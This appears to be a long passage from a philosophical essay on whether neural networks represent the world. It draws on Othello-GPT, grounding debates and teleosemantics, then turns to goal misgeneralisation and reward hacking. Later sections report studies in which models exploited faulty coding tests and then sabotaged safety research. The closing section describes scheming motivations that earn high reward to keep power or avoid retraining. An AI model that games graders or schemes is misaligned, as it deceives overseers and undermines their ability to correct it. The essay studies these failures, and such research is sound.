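These interventions put errors into the network, whereas Harding's test for misrepresentation requires correcting errors the network makes on its own. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This is much higher than the 0.01% reported by Li and colleagues because it includes every illegal move, not just illegal top predictions. Probes could distinguish legal from illegal moves, but Cao and colleagues didn't alter the activations, so their results don't show whether mistaken representations of the board cause the illegal predictions.

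A good place to look for such mistakes is just after a player has had to pass. The list of moves doesn't mark a pass, so a network that missed one might represent every disc on the board as belonging to the wrong player. In *How High Is 0.6?*, the top prediction was illegal 1.33% of the time after a pass, compared with 0.06% overall. If correcting the network's representation of the board in these cases made its predictions legal, that would be strong evidence of misrepresentation.

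### Other games and other networks

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the research to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and found that the features were similar across models. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence that the models learn the board. It is good evidence that the models contain information about the board, but similarity between models doesn't settle what their states represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this point about broader claims that large models are converging on a shared representation of reality. Similar states in two models can correlate with the same several things, and then the disjunction problem arises for both models.

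*MetaOthello* (2026) provides evidence about use from networks that learned more than one version of Othello's rules. A direction that changed the represented state of a square in ordinary Othello worked about as well in a variant as the variant's own direction, even when the two directions were only moderately similar. The later layers therefore seem able to use the same board states for different games.

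The results for chess are much less favourable. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks and played them against programs that used only legal moves to try to provoke illegal replies. The most effective program, which chose whichever move made an illegal reply most probable, succeeded in at least 97% of games against each of the twelve networks trained on random games. Another program chose moves that made a probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. If the networks relied on what the probe was reading, this should have worked well, but it succeeded less often than random legal moves did against each of the twelve.

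Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board states they extracted play no causal role in most of the networks' predictions. But their probes read the last layer, after which the network has little processing left, so other board states in the middle layers may still affect the predictions. They also trained half of their networks to report the board as well as the next move. In those networks, training favored keeping information about the board even if it never helped with moves. The function of that information might be to support the report, with the probe using it to produce that report.

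### Structural correspondence

These tests check whether a particular state goes with a particular fact. Some philosophers instead start from the relations among states. They compare representation to a map, which represents a city because distances on paper match distances on the ground. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with things in some domain so that the relations among the states match the relations among the things. In a rat's brain, for example, some cells are active at particular places, and cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected. In several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest path.

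Iwan Williams applies this approach to language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* He warns that such matches are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. A match therefore gives states content only if the system exploits it, which means that later processing is sensitive to the relations among the states and the system's success depends on how closely those relations match the domain. The frog's brain may be sensitive to the distances between its patterns of activity, but the frog's success at catching flies doesn't depend on how well those distances match the asteroids.

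Othello-GPT contains a match of this kind. When Li and colleagues plotted the directions their probes used for the squares, the directions formed a shape somewhat like the board, with neighbouring squares close together. But an untrained network showed a jumbled version of the same grid, so training can't account for all of it. To test whether the network uses the grid, researchers would have to move the directions relative to one another and see whether the predictions got worse, because changing the owner of one square doesn't test this.

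Williams finds better evidence of sensitivity to relations in work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They extracted a vector that a language model adds to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model processed "China" made it favour "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this can't be the whole mechanism.

What counts as success depends on training. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but few people have heard the news. A model that has only been pre-trained still answers "Warsaw", and this counts as a success, because pre-training shaped the model to give likely continuations and most people would still write "Warsaw". If preference tuning has since rewarded the model for correct answers, the same answer is a failure. Williams thus derives the standard of success from training history, whereas Harding stipulates it.

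What a model was trained to do affects how to interpret experiments on it. In *More than Correlation* (2023), Chen, Gan and others changed two models' activations for city names so that they matched the cities' real coordinates less closely. The models then got worse at naming the country each city was in. Williams points out that both models had only learned to predict text, so the experiment should have measured whether their answers became less probable as text, not whether they became less accurate. To show that the models exploit the match with real geography, researchers would also have to weaken the rival match between the activations and how people use city names, and compare the effects.

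## Whether language models represent the world or only text

Pre-training rewards a language model only for predicting text. If a state's function depends on what training kept it for, pre-training seems to give states only functions that concern text. A state that becomes active when the model processes text about Paris might then be about the word "Paris" and the words that usually surround it, rather than the city.

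### The Vector Grounding Problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything in themselves, rather than only to the people who read them. He imagined someone who knew no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask the same question about language models, which work with lists of numbers instead of symbols.

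Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. The octopus has no idea what "coconut" stands for, so its messages seem to mean something only to the castaways.

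Researchers use "grounding" for several different things, including links from a word to an image inside the system, to other words or to entries in a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these links only connect one representation to another, and that the connection that matters is between a representation and something in the world. They think that for this connection to exist, a state of the system must carry information about the thing because of some causal connection with it, and the state's history must have given it the function of carrying that information.

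They think language models easily meet the causal condition. People who had seen fires wrote about them, so text about fire carries information about fire. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection with enriched uranium, and they can still think about it.

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) objects that an inherited connection to the world is not enough. If someone takes away the fly, the signal in a frog's brain stops, whereas a model's states change only when the text does. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars with a model trained on Earth. It will keep suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text written on Mars. But this shows only that the model's information is out of date. A settler who had read only old books might give the same advice, and the advice is wrong only if it is about what is outside the door.

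### Proximate and ultimate functions

The condition about function is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions, which are broader goals that it achieves by predicting tokens. Success at the proximate function depends only on text, but success at an ultimate function, such as describing the world accurately, can depend on what the world is like.

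A part's function often differs from the criterion by which it was selected. Natural selection favours whatever increases reproduction, but the function of an eye is to see. So even though pre-training rewards only prediction, that doesn't settle what each state inside the model is for. To argue that a state represents the world, we need some reason to think it helped prediction because it matched something outside the text.

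Coelho Mollo and Millière think preference tuning gives the clearest reason to believe that language models represent the world. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. They argue that tuning on these choices selects internal states for carrying information about the facts, because that information lets the model produce the answers that judges prefer. This holds even if the model still gets things wrong. They think tuning for helpfulness has a similar effect, because an answer's helpfulness depends on more than how it reads.

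Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that pre-training puts strong pressure on a model to track the hidden causes of text. There are far fewer facts than ways to describe them. Suppose a body of text says which country each of 100 cities is in, and uses the same 1,000 phrasings for each city. A model could memorise all 100,000 sentences, or it could store 100 facts and 1,000 phrasings. The second option takes much less storage, and it also lets the model complete sentences it has never seen.

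Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose internal states representing the board help it predict legal moves. They expect such results only in limited domains, since a game has fixed pieces and explicit rules, which most conversation lacks. They also suggest that a model can acquire a temporary function from the examples in a prompt, as when it learns to match colour words to points in a colour space. This is less convincing, because the model gets no feedback on how well it did and its weights don't change, so nothing causes the network to keep a state because of its effects.

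### Grindrod's objection

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that either kind of training gives a model's states functions that involve the world. He imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model would presumably predict that language well, so good prediction doesn't require a connection with the world. He also thinks preference tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's words have meaning. GPT-3 was already impressive before anyone tuned it, and its abilities made people wonder whether it used words meaningfully.

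In a 2025 revision of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive performance is separate from meaning. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive outputs without having such states. A small amount of tuning can change what counts as success for a model, even if it adds little to what the model can do.

The reply seems right. In Williams's example of the Polish capital moving to Kraków, tuning turns the answer "Warsaw" from a success into a failure without changing the answer. Grindrod's artificial language also differs from Othello transcripts. If no facts lie behind the text, a model has none to track, but the moves in an Othello transcript depend on a board.

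A version of Grindrod's worry remains for components. Most of the states that a preference-tuned model uses already existed after pre-training, so tuning can't have given them functions by creating them. It could still have given them functions by maintaining them, just as natural selection may maintain feathers because they enable flight, even though they first evolved for warmth. Researchers would have to show this for each state, because preference tuning alone doesn't give every state in a model a new function.

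### The meaning of a model's words

Grindrod still thinks that language models use words meaningfully, because words have meanings that don't depend on what is inside the speaker. He draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Producers deal with the named thing directly and add information about it. Consumers only pick up the information and use the name. Everybody alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet can still talk about Aristotle. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod leaves this requirement out.

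He also draws on Millikan's account of language, on which people keep using a word because it serves both speakers and hearers. A particular use of the word is meaningful if this history of use helps explain why someone or something produced it. A sentence that an ant happens to trace in the sand fails this test. Grindrod thinks the output of a program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one also fails, but that a large language model's output passes because the model has become sensitive to the factors that led people to use the words.

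In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue, by contrast, that a model's outputs could have literal meanings only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, and that it cannot plausibly have them.

Even if Grindrod is right, his account covers only the meaning of a model's words, not the states that produce them. A name mover head that copies "Mary" may put a meaningful name into the output without representing Mary. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also sets the internal states aside. He treats a language model as philosophers of science treat other models, and concludes that it represents a class of appropriate text that its makers construct. On this view, what the model represents depends on its makers, not on why training kept any of its components.

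### Truth or the judge's opinion

Even if preference tuning gives states functions that reach beyond text, those functions may concern the human judge's beliefs rather than the facts, because, as Cojocariu points out, the judge compares an answer with what they believe. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, similarly uses teleosemantics to argue that the states of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics (how often words appear together) and that tuning redirects these states towards human beliefs.

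Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one true answer and one false one. The judge chooses the false answer 100 times because of mistaken beliefs, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A state that favours the true answer matches the judge's choice in 900 pairs, while a state that favours the answer the judge believes matches it in all 1,000.

To see what training does with these two states, suppose that the model's preference between two answers is

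preference = a × truth + b × opinion

Each signal is 1 if it favours the first answer and −1 if it favours the second. The weights a and b start at 0. The model turns the preference into a probability in the usual way, so a preference of 0 means 50%. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the judge's choice.

At the start, the average loss falls at a rate of 0.4 as a increases and at a rate of 0.5 as b increases, so training strengthens both signals. If the model had only the truth signal, a would settle at about 2.2, where the model gives the true answer a 90% chance of being the judge's choice. With both signals, b keeps growing while a levels off at about 1.1. From the first step onwards, b is larger than a, so the model ranks the judge's choice higher in all 100 disputed pairs.

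Training favours the opinion signal, but it strengthens the truth signal too. The feedback weakened the truth signal on the disputed pairs, so the signal persisted because it agreed with the judge on the other pairs. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, satisfying the judge looks like the ultimate function, with tracking the truth as a means to it.

Neander and Millikan disagree about whether a means can fix a state's content in the case of the frog. Suppose a frog snaps at 1,000 small, dark, moving things, 900 of them flies and 100 of them specks of dirt. Neander goes by what selection shaped the frog's signal to respond to, so on her view the signal is correct all 1,000 times. Millikan goes by what made the response useful, so on her view the signal is correct only 900 times.

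One can apply both approaches to the model by putting reward in the place of survival:

| State | What it responds to | What the benefit depended on | Content by Neander's approach | Content by Millikan's approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog's signal | Small, dark, moving things | Food | A small, dark, moving thing is there | Food is there |
| Truth signal | Which answer is true | The judge's choice | This answer is true | The judge will choose this answer |
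| Opinion signal | Which answer the judge believes | The judge's choice | The judge believes this answer | The judge will choose this answer |

Millikan's approach generally fits gradient descent better than Neander's, but here its answer is less favorable to Coelho Mollo and Millière. On Neander's approach, they can say that some of the model's states are about the facts, provided those states track the truth even when the judge doesn't.

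A defender of their view might compare the judge's opinion to light, but the comparison fails when the light or the opinion is misleading. A frog's eye responds to light, and selection favoured this only because the light came from something worth eating. The defender might argue that the judge's opinion is likewise just the means by which facts affect training. But a frog fooled by a trick of the light gets nothing to eat, because its benefit depends on the object the light normally comes from. A model that shares the judge's mistake still gets the full reward, so its benefit depends on the opinion itself.

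Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the traditional worries about determinate content as misguided, because they see theories of content as scientific theories that should explain what systems do. That is a reasonable response to the frog, which will snap at the speck of dirt whichever description is correct. But it doesn't remove the need to choose between truth and opinion, because the two signals favour opposite answers on the disputed pairs. Researchers could test for the difference by tuning two copies of a pre-trained model with judges who are mistaken about different subjects. A state that tracks opinion should come to differ between the copies on those subjects, unlike a state that tracks the truth.

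Cojocariu objects more generally that a model's connection with the world derives from its judges. A frog whose signal misfires goes hungry, but nothing comparable happens to a model that gets a fact wrong. This difference matters less on the stabilisation view, on which feedback can confer functions without any threat to survival. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that people can alter the training text and the ratings however they like, so nothing guarantees that a model's states match the world. But a state's function depends on the feedback it actually received. An experimenter could also raise frogs on pellets, and that possibility doesn't change what the signals of wild frogs are about.

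### Feedback from outside the text

When a program rewards a model for writing code that passes tests, the reward depends on what the code does rather than on anyone's opinion of it. The model may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, but a judge's false belief can't lead to a reward. This kind of training is better evidence than preference tuning that a model has states that track something outside the text, though only for the subjects the training covers.

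Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world. They consider CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions, a poor candidate because its training rewarded only this matching. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps and a separate controller carries them out. Nobody trains the language model further on whether the robot succeeds, so its states gain no new functions from the robot's body. By contrast, developers trained RT-2 to turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this plausibly gave some of its states functions tied to handling objects successfully.

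This seems correct about SayCan but is less clear for CLIP, because their own argument about pre-training might apply to it. Tracking what is in a picture may well be the most efficient way to match it with its caption, just as tracking the board is a good way to predict moves.

### When predicting text requires tracking the world

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, works out which differences in the world a model must keep track of to predict text as well as possible. He starts with a finite set of possible states of the world. Each state determines how likely every next token is in every context. A model's encoding sorts these states into groups, and the model makes the same predictions for all the states in a group. He proves that

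lowest possible loss = unavoidable uncertainty + cost of merging

The unavoidable uncertainty is the loss that would remain even if the model knew the exact state of the world. The merging loss is the average extra loss from using one blended prediction for several states. It is zero exactly when the states in each merged group predict the same text in essentially every context that occurs in training.

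For example, suppose a town is equally likely to have a bridge or a ferry. After "They crossed the river by", the next word is "bridge" 90% of the time if the town has a bridge and 10% of the time if it has a ferry. The rest of the time, the next word is "ferry". A model that distinguishes the two cases has an average loss of about 0.325. A model that merges them gives each word a probability of 50% and has a loss of 0.693, which is 0.368 higher. If only one context in 100 depends on how people cross the river, merging the cases raises the average loss over all contexts by 0.0037.

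Such a small benefit may not preserve the distinction if training also favours simpler encodings. Dalla Riva models this preference as a penalty of β for each unit of information that the encoding keeps about the world. Distinguishing two equally likely cases takes 0.693 units, so the distinction between bridge and ferry is worth keeping only if β is below about 0.0053. The model should first lose the distinctions that improve prediction least per unit of information. Dalla Riva does not claim that gradient descent minimises this penalised loss.

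He also considers what happens when developers mix a second set of tasks into training. Let the separation between two states of the world be a measure of how differently they predict the right outputs, averaged over the tasks. Suppose that a model keeps two states apart only if their separation exceeds some threshold. The share of new tasks then has to be greater than

(threshold − old separation) / (new separation − old separation)

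With a threshold of 0.01, an old separation of 0.002 and a new one of 0.1, the new tasks need to make up just over 8% of the mixture. This bears on Grindrod's objection because a fairly small amount of extra training can determine whether a model keeps a distinction at all, but only if the new tasks reward that distinction much more strongly than the old ones did.

Dalla Riva checked the theory on finite examples, where he could calculate everything exactly, and on very small transformers, the type of network that language models use. In one experiment, he trained networks to predict code in Lisp, a programming language that uses many nested brackets, and varied how much of the bracketed code they saw. He then tested whether the networks predicted correctly bracketed code better than the same code with its brackets shuffled. Networks trained on code without brackets scored −0.002, which indicates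 no preference. The score rose to 0.46 with a tenth of the available bracketed code and to 0.78 with all of it. The training data did not label which code was correctly bracketed, so the networks learned the distinction from prediction alone.

Another experiment tested distinctions that training had not required. Networks trained on English, French and German text predicted Italian and Finnish less well, and did worse still on the Voynich manuscript, which is in an undeciphered script. They also disagreed with one another more on the unfamiliar languages. Almost any theory of learning, including this one, would predict these results.

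These experiments provide little evidence about whether language models track the world, because the "states of the world" in them were languages and arrangements of brackets, which are features of text. The theorems also describe the best possible predictor, which gradient descent may not find. Dalla Riva uses "representation" to mean only that a model's predictions differ between two states. A model can meet this definition without having any internal state whose function is to record the difference.

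The theory does help decide between truth and opinion. Suppose each state of the world includes both a fact and what people believe about it. If the text depends only on the belief, two states with the same belief predict the same text, whatever the fact. The simplest encoding that merges states without making predictions worse therefore keeps the belief and discards the fact. Williams's pre-trained model, which still answers "Warsaw", is in this position. The same reasoning applies to preference tuning if the reward depends only on the judge's opinion.

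Facts often affect text in ways that don't depend on what people believe about them. Doctors who think a drug is harmless may still describe the symptoms of patients who took it. A model that tracked only the doctors' opinion of the drug would predict those descriptions less well than one that tracked what the drug does. Where such effects are common enough, pre-training should favour tracking the fact as well as the belief. This would count against the claim that pre-trained states represent only co-occurrence statistics. Othello-GPT is an extreme case because its training games were made of random legal moves, so beliefs about the board had no influence on them. For ordinary text, researchers could look for a subject on which most writers are wrong but still report details that point to the truth. They could then alter the model's state for the fact, leave its state for the common opinion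 unchanged, and test whether it gets worse at predicting those details.

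## When the rewarded effect is not the intended one

If a component's function is the effect that training kept it for, that function may be one the trainers didn't want. Suppose a program grades a model's code by running it on a few test cases, and some of the model's attempts pass because they list the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Passing earns reward, so training strengthens whatever in the network picks out the expected answers and copies them. Exploiting the grader is then that component's proper function, and the component fails at it when it misses an answer it could have copied.

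The account can give a component a function its trainers didn't intend, but that isn't a good reason to reject it. On Garson's view, cocaine can give the brain's reward system a function that harms the person. The trainers can still complain that the model doesn't do what they built it to do, but that complaint is based on their intentions and doesn't mean that any component is broken.

### Three failures and how to tell them apart

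The remedy for bad behaviour depends on what went wrong. CoinRun, a simple video game, illustrates three possibilities. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and lava to reach a coin. A component that times jumps might misjudge an ordinary gap and drop the agent into the lava, which is a malfunction. A component that steers the agent to the right, where the coin always lay during training, might keep doing so after the coin is moved. That component still does what it was selected to do, but in conditions where this no longer helps. If the programmers had mistakenly rewarded the agent for touching the end wall, training would have selected components for getting the agent to the wall.

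Two checks distinguish a system trained on a mistaken reward from one that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. The first is to score the behaviour with the reward used in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system trained on a mistaken reward scores highly while doing something unintended, whereas an agent that runs past a moved coin scores poorly. The second is to return the system to its training conditions.

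| What happened | Score under the training reward | Behaviour in training conditions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping component misjudged a gap | Low | Still falls short | More training |
| Steering component ran past a moved coin | Low | Reaches the coin | More varied levels |
| Training rewarded touching the wall | High | Touches the wall | A different reward |

More training with the same reward and levels might improve the jumping, but it would only strengthen the habit of touching the wall.

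### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 automatically generated CoinRun levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but pursued the wrong thing.

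An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels in *CoinRun* (2023). Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a simple program that ran and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The researchers attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the far wall with the coin in view behind it.

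When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin, and placing it at random in more levels helped further. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Other games may need more variation. An agent trained to find cheese near the corner of a maze kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area.

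That 2% was enough is surprising, because an agent that just runs right loses so little reward in such training. If it still gets the coin in 55.5% of the altered levels, it misses the coin in only about 0.9% of all levels, and its average reward is 0.09 points below the maximum of 10. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) argues more generally that pursuing the wrong goal is nearly optimal on average when situations that separate the two goals are rare. It proposes training the agent to minimise its largest expected regret instead. Regret in a level is the best possible reward minus the reward the agent got, so it is the full 10 points wherever the agent misses the coin. This training therefore gives rare levels much more weight. In theory, an ideal version of it prevents the problem, while current versions reduce it.

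Two parts of the same agent's network, the critic and the actor, also learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic predicts future reward, and the actor chooses moves and learns from the critic's predictions. The critic predicted far more reward near the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, but the actor continued through it all 114 times it got there. So the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

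### Effects that always coincide

In the original training levels, an agent that looked for coins and one that just ran right could have made exactly the same moves and earned the same reward. If the steering component's function depends on this history, it is unclear whether that function is to move the agent right or to get the coin.

A component can have a determinate function even when two of its effects occur together. A heart makes noise whenever it pumps, but its function is to pump because only the pumping helped earlier animals survive. The same reasoning rules out touching the wall as the function here, because the game rewarded the agent only for getting the coin. But the agent got the coin by moving right, so moving right and getting the coin both help explain why training kept the component.

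In every training level, moving right also got the agent the coin, so the training history doesn't settle which of the two is the component's function. The same problem arises for the frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. Neander's approach suggests that the function is to move right, because the component never responded to coins. Millikan's suggests that it is to get the coin, because that is what made moving right useful. On her approach, the component fails to achieve its function when the coin is moved, though it isn't defective. Adding training levels with moved coins would resolve the ambiguity, since a component that only moved the agent right would then lose reward.

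Armstrong and colleagues' own method gets the missing information from a person. It produces two hypotheses about what the reward was for, and the person chooses between pictures that illustrate them. After that single choice and further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

When training rewards two goals equally, which one the network learns depends on which is easier for it to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in training had favoured colour over shape.

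### What training reinforces when a model exploits its grader

The reward in CoinRun was correct, but the training levels varied too little. Reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend, results from a flawed reward. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study of reward hacking in the environments the company uses to train its own models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the study's design. The Anthropic researchers told a pre-trained model about ways to exploit coding tasks, either in its prompt or through additional training documents, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks that could be exploited in those ways. The models that learned to exploit the tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety research.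 When the training prompt said that such exploits were acceptable, the models still used them but did not misbehave more widely.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same pattern in a model with 70 billion weights. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and trained the model five times in each condition. By the end of training, the models that learned to exploit the tests did so almost every time. Without permission in the prompt to exploit the tests, these models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on an average of ten measures of misalignment. With permission, they scored very similarly to models that had never learned the exploits.

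The wider misbehaviour received no reward, because the grader scored only code. By the criterion for components, it is a by-product of whatever training did strengthen. Components that disregard the user's wishes may help to produce the exploit when the model has no permission for it, and the gradient would then strengthen them. If the user permits the exploit, components that follow instructions may produce the same code. This would explain why the same rewarded output can have different effects on the network, but none of these experiments identified the components involved.

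Permitting a behaviour in the training prompt may also leave training with less to change. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of unwanted behaviour, such as code that passes only the visible test. When the training prompts asked for this behaviour, the models showed less of it later under ordinary prompts. Instructions that produced the behaviour more strongly before training were generally better at preventing the model from learning it. This may be because the instruction makes the gradient smaller. If we treat an answer as a single choice with probability p, the loss −log p pushes up its raw score at a rate of 1 − p. An exploit with a probability of 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, but if the instruction has already raised its probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1.

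Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's attitude beforehand. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented exploits as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described exploits favourably, even under hostile questioning. But after reinforcement learning without permission in the prompt, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than all five runs without the documents. If the documents made no difference, the chance of those four runs getting the four highest scores would be 1 in 126. The documents had already raised misalignment somewhat on one test, but the difference remained when they left that test out. A model's stated opinion of its behaviour is evidently a poor guide to what further training will reinforce.

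A different set of documents linked exploits to judging actions by their consequences. After reinforcement learning, the model more often answered ethical questions by judging consequences, although the grader had never rewarded such answers. This is good evidence that rewarding one disposition can also strengthen another.

The broader findings don't hold everywhere. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, got several openly available models to exploit coding tasks reliably, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent and permission had no clear benefit. They ran each prompt wording only once, so Jose and Stastny's five runs per condition are better evidence that permission can work, though whether it does may depend on the model and the training method.

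Training with permissive prompts can also leave a problem that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained this way could behave well on standard questions but badly when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if the new prompt meant the opposite. As in CoinRun, two things had always occurred together in training, in this case the permission and its wording, and the models had partly learned to respond to the wording. Training on the model's own outputs or including written reasoning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

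In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had declined across its models and suggested that better training environments were the reason. This fits the view that the reward environment determines what training reinforces, but the models presumably differed in other ways too.

### Functions for parts and goals for whole systems

A heart has a function but no goals, so functions alone cannot justify the claim that an agent has learned the wrong goal. Butlin argues that reinforcement learning can give a whole system goals, while supervised learning, which supplies the correct output for each input, gives only functions to the system's parts.

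AlexNet, the image classifier, learned by supervised learning. Its label for one picture had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to give a label because of what the label would lead to. DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score, could learn to make a move that scored nothing but made later points possible. It did this by estimating the total future reward from each move and correcting the estimate by

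error = reward + γ × value of the best next move − current estimate

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose that picking up a key scores nothing but lets the player open a door worth 10 points, which ends the game. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects half of each error. The first time the player opens the door, the error is 10 and the estimate for opening it becomes 5. The next time the player picks up the key, the error is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, and the estimate for picking it up becomes 2.25. The system has begun to value the key for what it leads to.

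According to Butlin, a system has goals if it learned to produce its outputs because they contributed to reward over a series of interactions. Whether a system has goals therefore depends on its history as well as its behaviour. DQN keeps its goals even after engineers stop training it, but a system that learned to copy all of DQN's moves through supervised learning would have no goals.

A language model that has only been pre-trained has no goals on this view, because its predictions in training don't affect the text that comes next. Reinforcement learning changes this, though not obviously in every case. Butlin excludes systems that merely learn which of several options earns the most reward, when choosing one doesn't change the situation they face next. Training a model on separate questions seems to fall under this exclusion if each answer counts as one choice. But the model produces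 an answer token by token, each token becomes part of the input for the next, and the score comes at the end. Training therefore credits early tokens for what they made possible. Butlin accepts a method that works similarly, crediting each action with the reward that followed it. The case is clearer when a model runs code, reads the error message and tries again. Language models trained like this seem to meet his conditions.

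Butlin defines a system's goals as standards of success that come from its training. The CoinRun agent learned its moves because they led to reward, so by his standard it does badly when it misses the coin. Langosco and colleagues instead infer the agent's goal from its movement to the right. Both uses of "goal" are legitimate, but only theirs lets us predict what the agent will do when the coin moves. Whether a system has goals in Butlin's sense is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is, because a copy without such goals could do everything the original does.

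### Reward as a cause rather than an aim

The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued since 2022 that a system trained by reinforcement learning need not want reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and moving the arm. The robot may later learn what the button does, but its training hasn't taught it to press the button itself.

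One reply is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce systems that seek reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the rewarded destination is always the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, natural selection favoured reproduction, but most animals don't have reproduction as an aim in itself.

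Turner's claim fits the etiological account well, because on that account a component's function is the effect that earned the reward, not the reward itself. He also points out that the reward strengthened the computations that were active when it came, which is a reason to look at those computations.

A model can exploit a grader without wanting reward. For example, a model that lists the expected answers may have learned only to pass tests. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he first did, because language models already know about reward from pre-training and reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to make reward a system's main aim.

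### The behavioural selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) start from the same process but try to predict its results. They call any computation that influences an AI's actions a cognitive pattern. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Some patterns are motivations, which favour whatever actions the AI expects to bring about a certain result. Motivations are a way of describing behaviour, so they need not correspond to identifiable components.

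Suppose a model faces 100 coding tasks, five of which have faulty tests that reject correct programs. A motivation to do what the developers want earns 95 points, but several others could earn all 100:

- Reward-seeking aims at the reward itself. More generally, a fitness-seeking motivation aims at being selected or at something that closely causes it.
- Scheming aims at a consequence of being selected, such as long-term power, and earns high scores in order to keep its influence.
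- A mixture of narrower motivations might favour correct programs in most tasks and passing the tests in the other five.

All three get the highest score, so developers can't tell them apart by reward alone, just as they couldn't tell seeking coins from running right. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that they could still lead to very different behaviour once the model is in use. To look for differences, developers could credibly offer the model high reward for something harmful. A reward-seeking model would accept, while one that wanted to keep its influence might refuse to avoid being retrained.

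A model trained on a flawed reward may still develop the intended motivation. It may never try the exploits during reinforcement learning, and what it learned in pre-training affects which motivations develop. Simpler motivations may also have an advantage. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking and other fitness-seeking motivations are plausible because they are simple and avoid unnecessary reasoning about means.

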